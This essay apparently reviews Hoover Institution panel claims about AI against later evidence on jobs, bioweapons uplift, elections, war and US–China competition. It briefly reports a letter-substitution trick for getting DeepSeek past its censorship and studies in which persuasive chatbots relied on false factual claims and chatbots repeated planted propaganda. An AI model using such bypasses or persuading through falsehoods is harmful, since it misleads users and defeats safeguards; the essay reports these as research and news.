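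Cochrane's remark about human capabilities is a good description of how the tool worked. The tool's makers had given extra weight to chats by the firm's top performers, so it was largely passing on their habits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that when software outages cut off the suggestions without warning, workers who had been using them remained more productive than before, apparently because they had learned something. But the result may not hold in every call centre. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that AI improved the conversations but not how well problems were resolved, and that it disrupted the work of top performers.

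Cochrane's conclusion about people with low skills doesn't follow from any of this. The novices in the study had already been hired for a fairly demanding technical job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or on the firm's overall demand for labour, and they noted that a firm might respond either by hiring more novices or by trying to replace them.

Making workers faster could either raise or lower employment. If 100 workers handle a fixed number of problems and each becomes 15% faster, 87 can do the job, and the other 13 keep their jobs only if the amount of work grows. If labour is the firm's only cost and it passes on the whole saving in lower prices, the amount of work rises by a factor of 1.15^e, where e is the elasticity of demand (how strongly customers respond to price). The number of workers needed then changes by a factor of 1.15^(e−1), so employment rises by 15% if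 e = 2 and falls by about 7% if e = 0.5. This calculation leaves out chatbots that deal with customers without any worker. Cochrane's typewriter example could support either side, since the typewriter created a huge occupation, typing, which the word processor later mostly removed.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has the best American data, drawn from payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at the firms in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that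 of their peers (0.89 divided by 1.10). This was mostly because firms hired fewer of them, not because they fired them.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson helped to show both that AI benefits novices most and that firms are hiring fewer of them in the jobs where people use it. These findings are compatible, because a tool that lets a beginner perform like someone with six months' experience helps the beginner who has it but can also reduce the number of beginners a firm needs. The payroll study finds that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

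Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's results don't show that AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called that diagnosis flawed in their critique of an earlier version of the paper. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen describe the results as early indicators rather than causal estimates, and say that the gap shrinks once they account for education and looks smaller in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which counts against interest rates as the cause, one of the main rival explanations.

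Worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. It had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after no such decline in any earlier quarter since 2009. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the call-centre workers who change jobs move to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only about one in nine moves into a better-paid technical job.

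The main evidence on the other side comes from the Philippines, where most of the workers in the original study were. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan cites industry figures that the country's contact-centre and business-process firms added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. This may be because AI makes it easier to move the work abroad. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. If so, Filipino workers may be gaining jobs that richer countries are losing, even as the total across countries shrinks. But Punongbayan points out that hiring might have been faster without automation, and the industry has cut its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million.

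### Biological weapons and cures

In August, Ferguson said that new chemical and biological weapons were the one thing about AI that really scared him. When McMaster was designing the future army, his team decided that it would need to be able to develop and test a vaccine within 24 hours, partly because AI might help someone design a pathogen. He expected the know-how to spread much more easily than before, and wanted research on countermeasures to start at once.

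Li agreed that the danger was real, but she made a point about biology similar to the one she had made about chips. She said that "a bunch of algorithm is not gonna cook up a chemical compound", because doing so also requires the enzymes and the molecules.

Cochrane was puzzled that there hadn't been more attacks already, since old-fashioned methods were available. McMaster credited intelligence work and the military defeat of the Islamic State, which had been trying to develop biological agents. Another reason is probably that the work is difficult. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the 1990s still failed. The FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to an American army scientist with years of relevant experience. If a shortage of expertise has helped prevent attacks, then McMaster was right to ask whether AI would remove that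 barrier, and the small number of attacks so far is not very reassuring.

Cochrane also argued that anything capable of so much damage could cure cancer, and that 99% of researchers were working on the good side. The best support for his optimism was Ferguson's favourite example, AlphaFold. DeepMind trained it on protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment, often over years, and it can predict a new protein's shape from its sequence in minutes or hours. DeepMind has released more than 200 million predictions, and two of its scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. Any drug developed from a predicted structure still has to pass laboratory tests and clinical trials. The 99% figure is also limited reassurance, because the damage from one successful attack doesn't depend on how many other people are looking for cures.

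Ferguson was only partly right in his understanding that there were careful restrictions on what AlphaFold could generate. DeepMind consulted outside experts and left viral proteins out of its public database, but it had also published the program's code in 2021.

The most direct evidence on McMaster's fear about know-how is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves a set of general laboratory tasks that together model the making of a virus. Half could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the usual safety filters. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

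Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. People with AI did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical one by about 1.4, but the plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn to handle cells by watching somebody do it.

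The trial doesn't test Li's argument directly, because the organisers supplied the materials and equipment that she thought would be an obstacle. Most of the novices failed anyway, so practical skill seems to be a further obstacle, one that nobody on the panel mentioned. That is modestly reassuring about beginners using the models of mid-2025.

The trial isn't strong evidence that those models were harmless. So few people finished that it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The organisers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed had also been much too optimistic about the novices. Models have since improved a great deal, and people have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. We also can't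 learn much from the results about trained biologists, who would be better at spotting the wrong answers that held the novices back.

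## Forecasts and professional judgement on elections, war and China

Nobody can run a randomised trial of a war or a national election, so the speakers' claims about these subjects were forecasts or, in McMaster's case, judgement based on professional experience. Ferguson gave a date for one of his forecasts, saying in the April Hoover Institution transcript that anyone who thought social media drove people crazy in 2016 should wait and see what language models could do in 2024.

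### Elections

The forecast came from a column he had just written for Bloomberg, *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them* (Ferguson, 2023). It argued that AI might destroy humanity without killer robots, by imitating people so well that it drove them "individually insane and collectively into civil war". The aliens of the title are language models, which he saw as inhuman minds trained to sound like us. He expected people with bad motives to use them to flood public debate with fakes, until citizens could no longer tell who was speaking or what had happened.

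His evidence was thin. He cited a Belgian man who killed himself after weeks of talking to a chatbot about climate change, which is a reason to worry about vulnerable users but is little evidence about elections. He also read out GPT-4's warning about deception and propaganda, and told Cochrane to take it from the machine. But he had just called GPT-4 a mimic, and if so, its warning mostly reflects what people have already written about those dangers.

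In August he added a theory that technologies spread first to nerds, then to crooks, then to campaign operatives. He asked Li why nobody was preparing for 2024, and she said she was losing sleep over it.

Cochrane thought the average person would need to learn "a little more skepticism", and said in August that humans already supplied plenty of disinformation. He also predicted in passing that people would learn to manipulate chatbots' answers, as they had with Google's rankings. That was a good guess. In March 2025 the ratings company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a Russian network of websites about a third of the time, although a later academic audit found a rate nearer 5%.

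Deepfakes did appear in 2024. Before the New Hampshire primary in January, a political consultant paid a magician $150 to clone President Biden's voice for a call urging Democrats not to vote. The call reached thousands of people, but investigators soon traced it, and Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the result of the presidential election, but warned that there was little data on how it affects voters.

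The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of political AI content from the 2024 elections around the world. Half involved no intent to deceive. In the other half, they judged that the same deception would usually have been cheap to produce without AI. This supports Cochrane, because cheaper fakes wouldn't change much if people could already make as many as they could find an audience for. There is little sign that language models caused the problems in American politics that year.

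Cochrane didn't mention that scepticism can also help politicians dismiss real evidence as fake. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris was made with AI. The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this tactic in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely dismissed a true scandal as misinformation won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. The experiments took place before convincing synthetic video became common, so the tactic may not keep failing against video.

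Besides deepfakes, which fabricate evidence of events, AI can influence people through chatbots that argue with them, and the experiments published on this in 2025 are more troubling. Roughly two months before the 2024 election, David Rand and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk with a chatbot that supported either Harris or Trump, and they reported the results in *Nature*. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect measured for video advertisements in earlier elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by about 1.5 points. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposing voters were around 10 points.

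Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues then studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. They tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and published the results in *Science*. Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, some of them false, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The participants knew they were talking to an AI, whereas Ferguson had expected the machines to succeed by impersonating people and exploiting their emotions.

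The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a political conversation, which most voters avoid. If one voter in a hundred had such a conversation and moved by four points, average opinion would move by only 0.04 points. A campaign would struggle to get many more people to talk to its chatbot. A company whose assistant people already use every day would not have that problem, so a slant in a popular assistant seems a greater danger than large numbers of campaign bots.

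The same power can work in favour of the truth. Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. In the column, Ferguson was wary of Reid Hoffman's proposal to "flood the zone with truth" using GPT-4, but it now looks more sensible than he allowed. By 2026 he was citing evidence that language models tend to narrow the range of popular opinion, whereas social media polarises it. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, doesn't mention how badly this evidence fits his forecast of civil war.

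It is too soon for comparable studies of the November 2026 midterms, but AI was a prominent issue in them. "The 2026 Midterms and AI", by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Ferguson had anticipated some of this. In the July Hoover Institution (2026) transcript, which has no speaker labels, the person who is evidently Ferguson blames the industry for raising money by telling investors that its technology might put everyone out of work or even kill them.

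### War and uncertainty

Much of McMaster's account of AI in war described what was already happening. Intelligence analysts have far more satellite images, intercepted signals, social media posts, informants' reports and interrogation records than they can review. Software can combine these, learn an enemy's usual pattern of behaviour and flag departures from it. McMaster said American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan had similarly merged databases to track people, money and weapons through terrorist networks.

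For targeting, a program classifies the objects in an image and sends the result over a network to a weapon, which he called a big cause for concern. He was also more interested in logistics than most people are. Armies usually service equipment at fixed intervals, so mechanics replace parts that still work and miss others that fail early. A company near Stanford was instead using data to predict failures, which would let the army send spare parts where it would soon need them.

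Cochrane couldn't see why McMaster wasn't more excited about AI. He imagined a crew driving a tank across the desert when a screen shows them where the opposing tanks are, lifting the "fog of war". McMaster had heard similar claims in the 1990s, when enthusiasts for a "revolution in military affairs" expected sensors and precision weapons to make the battlefield almost transparent. He thought AI would make war more uncertain, because each side would use it to deceive the other with false reports, contradictory information and deepfakes.

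The screen will also show many false alarms if enemy tanks are a small share of the vehicles in an area. If 100 of 10,000 vehicles are enemy tanks, a program that correctly classifies 95% of the tanks and 95% of everything else will find 95 tanks. It will also mark 495 other vehicles as tanks, so only about one mark in six will be right. Better software reduces the number of false alarms, but the enemy can raise it again with inflatable decoys.

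Events since 2023 have mostly supported McMaster's view. Israel had some of the world's best surveillance when Hamas surprised it in October 2023. Ukraine surprised Russia in August 2024 by invading the Kursk region, on a front that both armies watched constantly with drones. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of War* (Boyd, 2025) reports that both armies use AI to find targets, pilot drones and support tactical decisions, so both have whatever clarity it brings.

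In November 2025, Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official, gave the programme more examples of countermeasures. She said Russian jamming had made some of America's best satellite-guided weapons much less effective (Hoover Institution, 2025). Jamming also cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, and Ukrainian engineers have responded with software that steers the drone over the last stretch without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that this raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Cochrane had asked whether AI would favour attack or defence, and in this case it favours attack, at least until somebody finds a way to counter the software.

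The American war with Iran in 2026 shows the uses and limits of Cochrane's screen. According to a Financial Times report that Ferguson quotes, the Pentagon said it struck more than 2,000 targets in four days, with help from Palantir's Maven system and Anthropic's Claude. Ferguson suspects that such reports exaggerate AI's part. He also points out that finding targets so quickly used up weapons that will take many months to replace, and that in June the United States still couldn't reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had closed with threats, mines and a few drones. McMaster has long complained that Americans expect each new war to be different from the last, and in PolicyEd's *Change and Continuity in War* (2025) he says they focus on change and neglect what stays the same.

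### The decision to shoot

Ferguson had a different worry about AI in command, which he took from *The Age of AI*, by Henry Kissinger, former Google head Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. A chess program gives up its own pieces more readily than human players do if this improves its position. Ferguson said a similar program in charge of an army might accept far heavier losses on its own side than a human commander would.

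This point is about what the program is designed to maximise. A chess program maximises its chance of winning (or its expected score), and a lost knight matters only if it affects that. Suppose one battle plan has an 80% chance of victory and would cause 1,000 deaths, and another has an 85% chance and would cause 10,000. A program that counts only victory picks the second. If its designers subtract one percentage point for every thousand deaths, the plans score 79 and 75, and it picks the first. The danger is real but not inherent in machines, and plenty of human generals have chosen plans like the second. In the 2026 paper, Ferguson shifts the claim slightly and says that commanders who use AI may become more willing to sacrifice their men, but his only evidence is the chess.

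He was wrong about American policy. In April he said that the Defense Department had ruled out letting AI decide to shoot and would use it only to assist humans. The department's Directive 3000.09, updated three months earlier, doesn't ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and in most cases senior officials must approve a system before development and again before use. A commander could meet the standard by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on. The US Navy's Phalanx gun has been able to detect and fire on incoming missiles by itself since about 1980.

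Cochrane ended the April discussion on what he called a note of agreement. He thought an international conference would "pretty much agree" not to put AI in charge of pulling the trigger. He was nearly right about nuclear weapons, since Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use them. Their statement didn't take long to reach, but it was short and included no means of verification.

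Agreement on other weapons has been much harder to reach. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat, in "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty", reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resists binding rules. Their agreement would be among the most important. Drones that can finish an attack after losing contact with their pilots are also making any such limit harder to accept.

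By then the American government had fallen out with one of its suppliers over the same question. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum to allow unrestricted use of its models, according to Brookings' *Does the Anthropic–Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI?* (2026). Anthropic refused to lift its prohibitions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. An opinion article on Fox News says that on 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The war with Iran began the next day, and CNAS's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2026) notes reports that American forces used Anthropic's technology at its start.

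According to CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), the Pentagon's reason was that it needed the most capable AI without guardrails to stay ahead of competitors. One can also reasonably argue that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how an army fights. But a company that declines to sell on those terms isn't necessarily a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, however, an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one.

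Cochrane had assumed that everyone would give the same answer about the trigger. Most governments may well prefer human control in principle, but the Pentagon would not accept it as a condition in a contract with an American company. Promising China human control would be even harder, because each side would have to trust that the other hadn't changed a weapon's software.

### China and the chips

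In April 2023 Ferguson said that three years earlier he would have given China a good chance of winning the AI race, but that it was "quite far behind" on language models. He attributed this to American export controls, which kept the most powerful chips out of China. This was a fair reading at the time. Baidu had presented its rival to ChatGPT the month before with a recorded demonstration, and its share price fell.

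McMaster then asked whether the Chinese Communist Party might fear language models. President Clinton had compared controlling the internet to nailing jello to the wall, and McMaster thought the Chinese had managed it pretty well. Cochrane hoped that forbidden information would get through because nobody understands what goes on inside a neural network, though he admitted that companies could also steer the answers. Ferguson replied that China could train an AI on all the world's information without letting its people see it, and that this was not technically difficult.

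The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 tested both arguments. *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment* (Goodrich, 2025) reports that the model performed about as well as ChatGPT and raised doubts about whether the United States was leading. American technology shares fell sharply. In that month's Hoover Institution transcript, Cochrane says that DeepSeek refused to discuss Tiananmen Square but would talk freely if the user replaced each letter "e" with a "3". McMaster expected the censors to improve.

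Cochrane and Ferguson were each partly right. Ordinary users of DeepSeek's app got the censored version, as Ferguson had predicted. But DeepSeek had also published the model's weights, which are harder for the Party to control than a service because anyone can copy them. Within weeks, the American company Perplexity had retrained the model to answer questions the Party disliked.

Cochrane thought the chip controls had backfired by spurring the Chinese to work out how to do without advanced chips. But DeepSeek still used them. Training V3, the model underlying R1, took about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, according to DeepSeek's technical report. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to the widely quoted $5.6 million, which leaves out earlier research and experiments. Nvidia had designed the H800 to fall just within the first American limits, and Washington banned its sale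 to China only in October 2023. The controls may have encouraged thrift, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on chips, not money.

Ferguson now said the United States could not win by "technological containment" and would need better engineering. McMaster still wanted export controls for technology that an enemy could turn into weapons, and complained that American investors had financed a company that supplied battlefield AI to the Chinese army. Cochrane was delighted that AI had become cheaper and that China had shared the method for free. Ferguson also warned that DeepSeek might alarm Washington into taking AI seriously, as AlphaGo's victory over China's best Go player had alarmed Beijing.

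The gap has since narrowed by at least one measure. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, a gap that "quite far behind" no longer describes. His comparison leaves out stronger models that American companies haven't released. It also doesn't measure how many copies of a model each country can run at once, which is where a shortage of chips hurts most. In cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap for open models at six to seven months.

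Cybersecurity had become the panel's main worry by July 2026. Ferguson said nobody could still believe in having no regulation at all, and described an attack that emptied the accounts of a second-tier bank. Cochrane had raised a similar fear about Chase the previous November, but he opposed holding back American companies when China was, by his estimate, only six months behind. McMaster, in what is evidently his part of the Hoover Institution transcript, expected a major cyberattack on the United States within a couple of years. He wanted defenders to use the new models first, and backup systems to restore services quickly because some attacks would succeed.

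Ferguson had gone further in his June paper, proposing an arms-control agreement in which the United States and China would stop the most capable models from spreading, and a binding agreement among companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. In 2023 he had treated America's lead as a chance to set standards, but he now thought the lead itself was dangerous, because China might move against Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, before the gap widened.

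Ferguson overstates America's lead. He quotes Anthropic's estimate that America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls, but a few paragraphs later he writes as if it already had that advantage. His account of the Cold War also fits poorly with his proposal. He says the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up, yet he thinks China should want to negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. The Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, and it built a bomb. If that history is any guide, Beijing will be readier to negotiate when the gap is small, so Ferguson's treaty would be more likely with Raschka's three-month gap than with an elevenfold one.
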